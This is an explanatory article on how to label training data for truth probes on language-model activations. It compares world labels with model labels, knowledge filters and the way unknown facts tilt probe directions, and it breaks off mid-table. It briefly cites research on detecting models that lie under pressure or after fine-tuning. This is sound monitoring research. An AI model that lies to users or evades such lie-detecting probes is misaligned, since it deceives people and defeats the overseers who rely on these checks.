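# Labelling truth probe data: facts about the world or facts the model knows

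## What is a truth probe, and what are the ways to label its data?

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts from a language model's internal activity whether the statement the model is processing is true. To build one, researchers collect statements labeled true or false, run the model on each, record some of the numbers inside it, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. They use truth probes to catch false output, test models for lying and study how models store facts. The labels usually come from an atlas, a database or a dictionary, but the classifier's input comes from the model, which has learned some facts wrongly and others not at all. Researchers therefore have to choose whether to label statements by what is true in the world or by what the model has learned, and decide what to do with statements about which the model has learned nothing.

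### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) called an activation. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) probes models including OPT-6.7b, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 activations in OPT-6.7b.

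Most probes use only one of these per statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) follows a common method. It gives the model a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France", keeps one chosen layer's activation at the final token, and fits the classifier on 70% of the statements, with the other 30% held back for testing. The final token is a natural choice because these models process text from left to right, so the model has not processed the whole statement until that token.

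A linear probe turns the activation into a single score:

s = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a number called the offset. The dot product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. A positive score means "true" and a negative score means "false". Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction an activation lies. Much of the literature calls w a "truth direction".

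*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) names two typical ways of finding w from labelled data, logistic regression and the mass-mean probe. Logistic regression converts the score s into a probability of truth, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so that a score of 0 gives 0.5 and a score of 2 gives 0.88. It searches for the w and b that give the smallest total penalty over the training set. The penalty is −log p for a statement labelled "true" and −log(1 − p) for one labelled "false", so a statement that scores 2 has a penalty of 0.13 if its label is "true" and 2.13 if its label is "false". The labels enter the calculation only through this penalty. If the label of a well-fitted statement is changed, its penalty becomes large, and the search adjusts w to reduce it.

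*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) defines the mass-mean probe as the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. Because it is computed directly from these averages, it requires no search.

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a mean of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then w = (2, 0), and an offset of −4 puts the zero score halfway between the means. A new activation of (2.5, 7) scores 2 × 2.5 − 4 = 1, so the probe classifies the statement as true. The 7 has no effect because the two groups have the same average second number.

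Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions from the same labels. If the statements also vary in some other respect, such as topic, and the direction for topic overlaps with the direction for truth, logistic regression tilts w to cancel the overlap, while the difference of means does not. Marks and Tegmark found that the difference of means, which they call the mass-mean probe, was about as accurate as logistic regression and that its direction had more causal influence on the model's output. For test data drawn from the same source as the training data, they add a correction, w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. All these versions depend on the labels to sort activations into a true group and a false group.

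### World labels and model labels

A world label marks a statement as true or false according to a reference source. A model label marks it according to the model's own answer when asked neutrally, meaning without pressure or instructions to play a part. In an example from *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026), asking what year the Eiffel Tower was completed is neutral, but it stops being neutral if the prompt adds that the user's boss says 1905 and that a helpful assistant must agree.

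*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The statement's world label is false because Bissau is the capital of Guinea-Bissau, but its model label depends on what the model knows.

- One model reliably places Bissau in Guinea-Bissau. Its model label is false, the two labels agree, and this is a known statement for that model.
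- Another model reliably places Bissau in Congo. Its model label is true and conflicts with the world label. This is a contrary belief.
- A model that met the name rarely or never in training may say Congo on one occasion and Gambia on the next. It has no view, and the statement is unknown to it.

If a question allows only the replies "true" and "false", a model will produce one of them even for a statement it doesn't know. Every statement can therefore be given a model label, but the labels for unknown statements are guesses.

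Words like "know" and "believe" have a limited meaning here. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests honesty in language models, defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided the answer stays consistent across related questions. If the answers are inconsistent, the benchmark records "no belief". This definition leaves open whether a model believes things as people do.

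Early work made world labels standard practice. For example, Azaria and Mitchell took their labels from reference tables, and Marks and Tegmark chose simple statements that their models very likely understood. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that world labels are poor proxies for what a model knows.

Suppose that, of 1,000 statements, a model knows 800, believes the opposite of the truth about 50 and has no view on 150. Half of the statements in each group are true. If the model guesses true or false with equal chance on the 150, about 75 of its guesses will match the world label. The world label and the model label will then differ on about 125 statements, made up of the 50 false beliefs and about 75 wrong guesses.

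### Lies and mistakes

A gap of 125 statements in 1,000 matters for truth probes because people want to use them for two different tasks, catching lies and catching mistakes. For many other purposes, a gap of that size would be tolerable noise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something one believes to be false, with the intention that the person believe it. A lie can still be true under this definition. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies to his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the man is somewhere else, but the comrade has gone to the cemetery, and the guards find him there. Someone who sincerely but mistakenly reports that an enemy has weapons is not lying.

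Ren and colleagues apply this to language models by comparing what the model states under pressure, what it believes, and what is true. They call a mismatch between statement and belief a lie, and a mismatch between belief and fact an inaccuracy.

When the model that reliably places Bissau in Congo tells a user that Bissau is there, it is making a mistake. A perfect detector of factual falsehood would flag the statement, but a perfect detector of the model's beliefs would not, because the model believes it. If pressure leads the same model to state that Bissau is not in Congo, only the belief detector would flag the statement, since it is true but contradicts the model's belief. The two detectors would never disagree on the 800 known statements.

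The same issue affects how researchers test lie detectors. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes is false, whether or not the speaker intends to deceive. They point out that a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The training may have changed its belief, or may have taught it to say the words automatically. A test that counts every such claim as a lie because the sky is blue may penalise a detector that correctly finds no lie.

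*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates mistakes in which the model does not hold the correct answer from those in which it holds the answer and still gets the question wrong. A probe meant to catch mistakes should ideally catch both kinds. But when the model does not hold the answer, its activations may contain nothing about the fact in question, and a probe can then only pick up signs that the question is unfamiliar to the model.

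### Four labelling schemes

There are four main ways to turn the 1,000 statements into training data. All four treat the 800 known statements the same way, because both labels agree on them.

| Scheme | Training statements | Label for the 50 contrary beliefs | Label for the 150 unknown statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| All statements, world labels | 1,000 | World label, against the model's answer | World label |
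| Known statements only | 800 | None (left out) | None (left out) |
| All statements, model labels | 1,000 | Model's answer, against the world label | Model's guess |
| Third class for unknown statements | 1,000 | True or false, from whichever source the builder prefers | "Neither" |

Using world labels for everything is the simplest option, because it doesn't require questioning the model and the same labelled dataset works for every model. World labels are still used even when the aim is to study a model's beliefs. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits a logistic regression to pairs of statements, one true and one false, about Spanish–English translations, number comparisons, cities and general facts, then uses the fitted probe to measure how coherent a model's beliefs are. This is reasonable to the extent that the model knows the facts. A current model very probably knows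 the number comparisons, but we can be less sure about the general facts, which come from a collection called CommonClaim. Marks and Tegmark, who used a version of CommonClaim as a harder test set, warn that their test sets of this kind include some ambiguous, malformed or controversial statements.

To train only on known statements, researchers apply a knowledge filter, a rule that keeps a statement if the model passes some test of knowing it. Tyagi and Heimersheim filter their data because they think a probe should detect a property of the model, such as dishonesty, and not factual accuracy. Lie detection studies often filter their data too. Cooney and colleagues build their prompted-lying dataset from questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) discards questions that the model ordinarily answers incorrectly. Filtering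 shrinks the training set, here by a fifth, and the set has to be rebuilt for each model. Along with the unknown statements, the filter removes the 50 statements on which the model holds a contrary belief. Those were the only statements on which a settled belief differed from the facts, so the remaining 800 cannot show whether the fitted probe tracks the model's beliefs or the facts.

A filter has to keep both true and false examples. In *Inside-Out*, a study of whether models hold more facts than their answers reveal, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sort question-and-answer pairs by whether the model knows the answer to the question and whether the answer given is correct. Their "knowledge-aware probing" trains only on known questions, with one correct and one wrong answer to each. The correct answer is the one the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. To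 get the wrong one, they sample with more randomness until the model makes an error. They want the probe to separate correct from wrong answers to the same question, rather than questions the model can answer from questions it cannot. They argue for this design on principle and did not test it against the alternatives.

Giving every statement its model label means that the labels come entirely from the model's answers and the reference source is not used. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) similarly trains linear probes on labels computed from the model's own outputs, without information about which answers were correct. Those probes predict the model's uncertainty, measured by how much its sampled answers differ in meaning, so they are not truth probes in the strict sense. For a truth probe, the problem is the 150 guesses, which may not split evenly between "true" and "false". Savcisens and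 Eliassi-Rad found that Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct chose "false" too often when they asked it to classify statements directly. If a model answered "false" to all 150 unknown statements, the training set would have 425 statements labeled "true" and 575 labeled "false", and about a quarter of the "false" labels would be guesses.

The last scheme gives unknown statements their own class. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad count a statement as true for a model if the model's internal knowledge supports it above some threshold, as false if that knowledge supports its negation above a threshold, and as "neither" otherwise. They fit three linear probes, each separating one class from the other two, and combine the scores into three probabilities.

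Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented entities to get examples of "neither", as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". No model can have learned where Staakess is. Their city dataset has 876 such statements in affirmative form, beside 1,392 true and 1,358 false ones about real places. A statement about a real place is labeled true or false even if the place was absent from the model's training data, and only statements about invented places are labeled "neither". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that the invented entities need further checking as stand-ins for real ignorance. The 150 unknown statements in the running example are like statements about a real but obscure town, and someone would have to identify them before moving them to the "neither" class.

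## How can one tell which statements a model knows?

Researchers use knowledge filters to infer what a language model knows from its answers. A filter can pass an unknown statement because the model guessed correctly, or reject a known one because the model failed the test even though it knew the statement. There are six main kinds of filter, and those that admit few lucky guesses tend to require more resources and reject more known statements.

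We can compare the filters on the 1,000 statements from the previous section, of which the model knows 800, holds a contrary belief about 50 and has no view on 150. If it always answers correctly on the 800 and incorrectly on the 50, any filter that checks answers against the world labels will pass all of the 800 and none of the 50, so the only errors will be lucky guesses on the 150. In practice, the model will sometimes answer correctly on the 50, so a few contrary beliefs will pass too.

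### Choosing famous facts in advance

The easiest filter is to pick facts that should appear many times in the training data of any reasonably capable model, as Marks and Tegmark did when they chose simple statements. This doesn't require testing the model, so the same dataset works for every model and the only work is choosing the facts.

Choosing well-known facts typically errs by including some that the particular model can't recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using page views to measure fame. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model could answer four separate questions about it. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages, but it knew only 84.6% of those without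 reasoning first. For the least-viewed fifth, the figures were 94.5% and 63.3%. Calderon and colleagues avoided the opening sentences of articles, so many of their facts are obscure details about famous subjects, and models would probably recall a larger share of simpler facts such as capital cities.

Selecting famous statements also doesn't remove those whose labels contradict what the model believes. Popular misconceptions are famous too, and a model may have learned one from many sources. The filter keeps such statements because it doesn't compare the model's answers with the world labels.

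### One correct answer to a neutral question

The simplest way to filter statements using the model itself is to ask it about each one once and keep those for which its answer matches the world label. The model needs to generate only one short answer per statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* has examples of suitable neutral wording, such as "Is the following correct?" and "Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?", each followed by the statement. The lie detection filters mentioned in the previous section work in much the same way.

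In the running example, the model answers all 800 known statements correctly and guesses right on about 75 of the 150 unknown ones. The filter therefore keeps 875 statements, or 87.5%, of which 8.6% are lucky guesses. More answer options would lower this share. With four options, a blind guess would be right a quarter of the time, and lucky guesses would make up about 4.5% of the statements kept.

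These figures are calculated as if a guess were equally likely to be either answer, but many models favour one. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which tests reasoning rather than factual recall, found some models strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". Current reasoning models were among those with extreme biases.

Suppose our model answers "false" whenever it doesn't know. It still gets 75 of the 150 unknown statements right, but all 75 are now false statements. The filter keeps 400 true statements and 475 false ones, and the model doesn't know nearly 16% of the false ones. Average accuracy doesn't reveal this bias, because the model scores 80% on true statements and 95% on false ones, which averages to 87.5%, the same as if it guessed "true" and "false" equally often. *Benchmarking LLM Competence* therefore reports the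 lower of the two accuracies instead of their mean.

### Agreement across repeated samples

One way to weed out lucky guesses is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and require a correct answer every time. The best-known scheme of this kind came from research on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether teaching a model new facts makes it more likely to get other facts wrong. They first had to sort questions by how well the model already knew the answers.

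They put each question to the model under ten prompts, each beginning with four example questions and answers. For each prompt they collected one greedy answer, in which the model always picks its most likely next token, and 16 randomly sampled answers. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to define four categories.

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
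|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% |

The Unknown label was mostly accurate. When Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on Unknown questions left out of the fine-tuning, the models answered at most 3.2% correctly. But with 170 attempts at a question, a model can reach the right answer by guessing. If each answer were an independent guess with a 2% chance of being right, the model would get at least one right answer on 97% of questions, and none of those questions would count as Unknown. The real effect is smaller because sampled answers to the same question resemble each other, but it does appear in relations with few possible answers. For example, questions about which country something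 is in were rarely labelled Unknown.

Later work mostly keeps only the questions at the two ends of the scale. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, sorted questions in the same way for Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, then kept only the HighlyKnown and Unknown ones. In their 2024 work on ignorance and error, Simhi and colleagues cut the procedure to six answers, one greedy and five sampled. A question counts as known if all six answers are correct and as unknown if none is. They found that changing the number of answers or the amount of randomness made little difference to the labels.

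*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) applied the six-answer test to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, the models got all six answers right about 66% of the time and none right about 30% of the time. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the figures were about 32% and 63%. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between, whereas MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown together made up 40% of the questions in the 2024 study by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues. The two studies used different models and questions, and a model also has far fewer chances to mix right and wrong answers in six tries than in 170. The small share of mixed results is therefore weak evidence that knowledge is nearly all-or-nothing.

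HACK also makes a rare attempt to check such labels by other means. It adds a vector to the model's activations that points from the average wrong answer towards the average correct one. Adding the vector might produce the right answer if the model knows it, but should have little effect if the model doesn't. On TriviaQA, the intervention corrected 13–21% of wrong answers to questions that the model had earlier answered correctly six times out of six, but only 5–7% of wrong answers to questions it had never answered correctly. The gap supports using the labels to sort questions into groups, but it can't confirm any single label, because the intervention failed on most questions of both kinds.

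Repeated sampling doesn't reliably filter out guesses on true/false questions, because the samples all come from the same model given the same prompt and can share a bias toward one answer. Six independent fair guesses would all be right on about 2 of the 150 unknown statements, which would be 0.3% of those kept. But if the model answers "false" with 90% probability whenever it doesn't know, it will get about 40 of the 75 false statements right six times in a row. If it always answers "false", all 75 will pass however many times the researcher asks.

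Open-ended questions have a similar weakness. A model that places every unfamiliar West African town in Nigeria will answer consistently about all of them but be right only about the Nigerian ones. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question and counted an error as consistent if all 15 meant the same as the wrong greedy answer. As models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. A standard detector that flags disagreement between samples did no better than chance on the consistent errors.

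Agreement across samples cannot show whether a consistent error is a contrary belief or a default guess like the Nigerian one. A filter that also checks the world label removes both. A researcher who wants pure model labels would omit that check, and the filter would then keep all 50 contrary beliefs in the running example, along with any unknown statements on which the model's guesses never vary.

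### A threshold on the logit difference

When the answer is a single word, sampling is an expensive way to estimate a number that the model computes anyway. Before a language model produces a token, it gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. A filter can compare the logits for "Yes" and "No" directly. Tyagi and Heimersheim use this formula:

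d = max L(t) over t in T_Yes − max L(t) over t in T_No

Here L(t) is the logit of token t, T_Yes is a set of tokens meaning yes, such as "Yes" and "yes", and T_No is the equivalent set for no. The formula subtracts the highest logit in T_No from the highest logit in T_Yes to give the difference d. If each set had only one token, the model would be e^d times as likely to answer "Yes" as "No". A difference of 0 would mean even odds, and a difference of 2 would mean odds of about 7.4 to 1. This requires one pass through the model per statement and access to its logits, which anyone who can read its activations normally has.

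Tyagi and Heimersheim applied the filter to a probe for spam emails, using Gemma-2-9b and several Qwen3 models. They gave the model some example emails with answers, then showed it a new email and asked for a one-word answer, Yes or No. They kept a spam email only if d was above 0 and an ordinary email only if d was below 0. For a second probe, which detects dishonesty, they used the neutral questions in the MASK benchmark and kept only cases where the model had answered those correctly.

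With a threshold of 0, the spam filter keeps an email whenever the model's single greedy answer is correct. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that this is permissive because it includes emails on which the model is highly uncertain. A spam email passes whether the model gives "Yes" a probability of 51% or 99%. They propose two stricter filters for future work. One requires the size of d to exceed some positive number δ. The other trains a probe on the difference between the model's activations for "The following email is spam" and "The following email is not spam", and uses the probe's score as the model's belief. This could detect beliefs that the model's answers don't show, but the data for one probe would then depend on the reliability of another.

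A positive δ helps if the values of d for unknown statements are centered on 0. Suppose the researcher asks whether each statement is true, and the values of d for the 150 unknown statements are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If δ is 1 and all the known statements pass this threshold, about 24 unknown statements also pass on the correct side, making up 2.9% of the statements kept. If the model instead leans towards "No", so that the mean is −1.5, about 52 unknown statements pass, nearly all of them false. A higher δ would remove more of them, but it would also start to remove known statements on which the model is less confident.

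Alternatively, one can measure the model's bias and subtract it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* describes a 2021 method in which Zhao and colleagues estimated a model's bias from an input with no content, and suggests that calibration can often remove such biases. Statements about invented places could also provide this estimate.

### Correct verdicts on a statement and its negation

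Another way to address bias is to ask the model about each statement and its negation. For "The city of Bissau is in Congo", the model passes only if it labels that statement false and "The city of Bissau is not in Congo" true. This requires two answers per statement, and someone has to write the negations.

If the two guesses are independent and fair, the model gets both right a quarter of the time. About 37.5 of the 150 unknown statements then pass, making up about 4.5% of the 837.5 kept. Fewer pass if the model leans towards one answer. If it answers "false" with probability p whenever it doesn't know, an unknown statement passes with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. At p = 0.9, only 13.5 unknown statements pass. If the model always answers "false" when it doesn't know, none pass, because it gets one verdict in each pair wrong.

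The calculation depends on the guesses being independent, and they may not be. A model that knows nothing about Bissau might still accept the statement and reject its negation because the name sounds Congolese. Those answers would be coherent but wrong. On other statements, the same habit would produce coherent guesses that happen to be right. If all the guesses were coherent in this way, half would pass, and lucky guesses would again make up 8.6% of the data. Real models probably fall between fully independent and fully coherent guessing.

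The negation should go in the statement, not in the question. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which studies the tendency to agree with assertions regardless of their content, criticizes an earlier experiment for adding phrases like "don't you agree" to its questions. A "yes" to a negative question can mean either agreement or disagreement, so a filter using such questions would misclassify some correct answers.

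### Open-ended recall

The filters that admit the fewest lucky guesses require the model to produce the answer itself. The researcher asks "In which country is the city of Bissau?" and checks whether the reply is Guinea-Bissau. If a blind guess succeeds 2% of the time, 3 of the 150 unknown statements pass, and they make up 0.4% of the 803 kept. The guess rate varies with the question. A model that can narrow Bissau down to ten countries from the sound of the name might guess right 10% of the time. If that rate held for all 150 unknown statements, lucky guesses would make up 1.8% of those kept.

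This table compares four of the filters. Each cell gives the number of unknown statements that pass and their share of all the statements kept.

| Filter | Fair, independent guesses | Always "false" when it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| One true/false question | 75 (8.6%) | 75 (8.6%) |
| Six true/false answers, all correct | 2 (0.3%) | 75 (8.6%) |
| Statement and negation both correct | 37.5 (4.5%) | 0 (0%) |
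| Open recall with a 2% guess rate | 3 (0.4%) | 3 (0.4%) |

One open question can cover both a true statement and a false one about the same subject, which makes it easy to keep the two classes equal in size. For example, a model that knows which country Bissau is in has the information to reject the statement that Bissau is in Congo. This works only for questions with a single right answer, because a model that can name one language spoken in Switzerland may still not know whether Romansh is another.

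Open-ended answers are harder to grade than true/false ones because the same answer can take many forms. Simhi and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. When they checked 40 supposed errors by hand, they found that one was essentially right. Calderon and colleagues instead used a language model as the grader, and a different model gave the same grade 98.2% of the time.

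Calderon and colleagues also have the strictest definition of knowledge among these studies. For each fact they wrote two questions that ask for one entity and two that run in the opposite direction, as in "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" and "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" They collected eight answers to each question and calculated its grade:

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

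A model knows the fact if g is above 0.5 for all four questions. Checking this takes 32 answers per fact. The full benchmark adds six tasks per fact and runs everything both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which costs about $500 for a frontier model.

The drawback of this strictness is that it rejects facts the model has stored. The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning first. This was partly due to the direction of the question: GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order. When models could choose from four options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognize some answers they couldn't produce.

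This matters for truth probes because a probe reads activations from a complete statement. The statement already contains the proposed answer, so the model only needs to recognize whether it is right. A recognition test is therefore closer to the probe's task than open recall is, but it is also much easier to pass by guessing. If open recall rejected a quarter of the known statements in the running example, the researcher would lose 200 usable statements to exclude about 72 lucky guesses that a single true/false question would have let in. That may be worthwhile for a large dataset, but with only a few hundred statements, a recognition test that controls for bias may be better. Calderon and colleagues controlled for bias in their four-option questions by shuffling the options so that the right answer appeared equally often in each position.

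### How wording changes the verdict

All these filters test knowledge with particular wording, and a different wording can change the result. Simhi and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and asked them again under different prompts. Some prompts were ordinary instructions to be accurate, while others had the model respond to a hesitant user or play a weak student. The models answered between about 4% and 14% of these supposedly known questions incorrectly, depending on the model, prompt and dataset. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

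The activations change with wording as well. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) rewrote true and false statements so that a human reader could still recover the facts. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, translated the statements into French and Spanish, and negated them. They trained and tested new probes on each version, so a drop in performance could not come from a mismatch between training and test wording. They also tried P(True), which compares the model's probabilities for the answers "true" and "false", much like a logit-difference filter.

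They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on simple statements, a linear probe, a non-linear probe and P(True) all started at 0.96 or higher. All three got worse as the text became less probable under the model, and P(True) declined fastest. A filter based on the model's answers may therefore start to reject facts while a probe can still separate true statements from false ones.

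Haller and colleagues then came close to testing the single-answer filter. They took MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and kept only the questions the model had answered correctly. Probes did better on this subset than on the full set, as expected if the subset contains more facts that the model knows. But as the wording grew stranger, probe performance fell about as quickly on the subset as on the full set. A correct answer in one wording is evidence that the model can tell true from false in that wording, but much weaker evidence that it can do so in others.

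One change, negation, barely affected the non-linear probe. This is encouraging for filters that rely on negated statements, although the model's answers may not survive negation equally well. Some of the other changes may exaggerate the problem. A typo in the name of an obscure town can turn it into a different name, and a model that then fails may still know the fact but be unable to tell which town is meant. Haller and colleagues note that not all of their changes are natural.

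Calderon and colleagues found much less sensitivity. They compared questions that closely followed the Wikipedia text with more natural rewordings, and none of 104 statistical tests showed a significant difference. Those tests compared overall patterns of performance, so results for individual facts could still have changed, with gains and losses canceling out. The rewordings were also fluent questions, a milder change than typos or inverted word order. Together, the results suggest that ordinary rephrasing has little effect on how many facts pass a filter but may change which ones do. It is therefore sensible to run a filter in wording close to that of the statements used with the probe, and to require success in more than one wording when resources allow.

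### Why a filter has to be rerun for every model

A list of known statements is specific to the model that was tested. Simhi and colleagues used the six-answer test to compare which questions Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B knew. For each pair of models, they divided the number of questions both knew by the number at least one knew, and got about 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions. If two models know equally many questions, an overlap of 0.64 means that each fails the test on about 22% of the questions the other knows. Reusing one model's list for the other would let in more unknown statements than testing with a single true/false question does in the running example.

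These three models are similar in size, and the mismatch is worse between models of different sizes. Calderon and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, had not encoded 85% of the facts they tested, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Contrary beliefs also vary between models. Tan and colleagues took the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, and found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

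The same model can need a new filter after further training. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on a mixture of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts and tracked its accuracy on HighlyKnown facts outside the training set. Accuracy peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the Unknown facts. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed stable. A researcher who probes a model fine-tuned to lie or to answer in a new style should therefore run the filter on the fine-tuned version.

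## What do unknown facts do to the direction a probe learns?

Filtering takes time and shrinks the dataset, so it is worth doing only if the unknown statements it removes harm the probe. The harm depends on how many there are and how they are split between the true and false classes. If they are equally common in both, they weaken the probe's signal but don't change its average direction. If they are more common in one class, the probe partly learns to detect familiarity, meaning how well the model recognises the things a statement mentions.

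### Missing signals and reversed signals

If a statement is unknown to a model, nothing in the model's activations can predict its world label. For example, if a village never appeared in a model's training data, the activations for "The village is in Peru" and "The village is in Chile" will differ because the words differ, but nothing in that difference will indicate which statement is true.

A contrary belief distorts the learned direction more than an unknown fact does. If a model reliably places Bissau in Congo, its activation for "The city of Bissau is in Congo" should resemble its activation for "The city of Paris is in France". The world label marks the Bissau statement false, so the training data contain a clear truth signal labelled as false.

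The effect on a mass-mean probe is easy to calculate. Let a_T be the average activation of statements the model takes to be true, a_F the average for those it takes to be false, and a_U the average for unknown statements. In each class, a share k of the statements are known, a share m are contrary beliefs and a share u are unknown. The class averages are then

μ₊ = k·a_T + m·a_F + u·a_U

μ₋ = k·a_F + m·a_T + u·a_U

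and subtracting one from the other gives

μ₊ − μ₋ = (k − m)(a_T − a_F)

The unknown statements cancel out wherever their activations lie. In the running example, k is 0.8 and m is 0.05, so the difference points in the same direction as with clean data but is 0.75 times as long. Each contrary belief shortens the difference twice as much as an unknown statement does, because it removes a known statement's contribution and then subtracts the same amount again. The direction would reverse only if contrary beliefs outnumbered known statements, which could happen in a collection of popular misconceptions.

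Shortening w makes the probe's probabilities less extreme but doesn't change the order in which it ranks statements. If w and the offset both shrink by a quarter, a statement that would have scored 2 scores 1.5, and its probability of truth under the logistic formula falls from 0.88 to 0.82.

### How much a filter gains

The formula gives the expected difference, but a researcher estimates it from a limited number of statements, so the estimate has sampling error. If activations are equally spread out within each class, this error is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of statements, and the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to (k − m)√N.

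The ratio is 0.75 × √1,000, or 23.7, for all 1,000 statements and √800, or 28.3, for the 800 known statements alone. Removing a fifth of the data therefore improves the ratio by about 19%. Without a filter, the researcher would need about 1,420 statements to do as well. Under these assumptions, a perfect filter helps whenever the model knows some but not all of the facts, because √k is then larger than k − m.

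A 19% improvement may have little effect on the finished probe. Suppose each activation has 4,096 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and the clean class averages are 4 units apart. The cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the clean one is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. Its expected value is about 0.60 with all 1,000 statements and 0.66 with the 800 known ones. With ten times as much data, the figures are 0.92 and 0.94. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the values would differ, but the gain from filtering still shrinks as the dataset grows.

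### When the direction turns

The unknown statements cancel only if they make up the same share of both classes. Suppose the model knows that 90% of the true statements are true but only that 70% of the false ones are false, and doesn't represent the rest as either true or false. This could happen if a researcher took the true statements from popular encyclopedia pages and built the false ones from a list of obscure place names.

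Imagine that each activation has two numbers, one for truth and one for familiarity. Known true statements lie at (1, 3), known false ones at (−1, 3) and unknown ones at (0, 0). Then

μ₊ = 0.9 × (1, 3) + 0.1 × (0, 0) = (0.9, 2.7)

μ₋ = 0.7 × (−1, 3) + 0.3 × (0, 0) = (−0.7, 2.1)

w = μ₊ − μ₋ = (1.6, 0.6)

Known statements alone would give w = (2, 0). Including the unknown statements shrinks the truth component by a fifth and adds a familiarity component, which turns w by 21 degrees.

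An offset of −1.6 puts the zero score halfway between the two averages. Known true statements then score 1.8, known false ones −1.4 and unknown ones −1.6, so the probe classifies unknown true statements as false and scores them slightly lower than known false ones. It also classifies a false statement about very famous things, at (−1, 6), as true, with a score of 0.4.

More data would reduce chance errors in the learned direction but would not remove its tilt toward familiarity. Familiarity helps predict the world labels in this dataset because three-quarters of the unknown statements in it are false. The tilt causes errors when someone applies the probe to other data, where unfamiliar statements may be true as often as false.

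In general, if the model knows a share k₊ of the true statements and k₋ of the false ones, and known and unknown statements differ by g in familiarity, then

w = (k₊ + k₋, (k₊ − k₋)g)

The tilt depends on the gap between the two shares. If a model knows only half the statements in each class, the gap is zero and w = (1, 0), which is weak but points in the right direction.

This is one reason to worry about biased filters. The 1,000 statements in the running example have no tilt under world labels, because the unknown ones are half true and half false. But if the model answers "false" whenever it doesn't know, a filter based on a single true/false question passes 75 unknown statements that are all false, so it introduces a tilt while removing noise. The table below applies both calculations to the schemes and filters from earlier sections, treating contrary beliefs as fully familiar to the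 model.

| Training data | Signal-to-noise ratio with fair guesses (unfiltered world labels = 1) | Tilt if the model says "false" when it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 statements, world labels | 1.00 | 0° |
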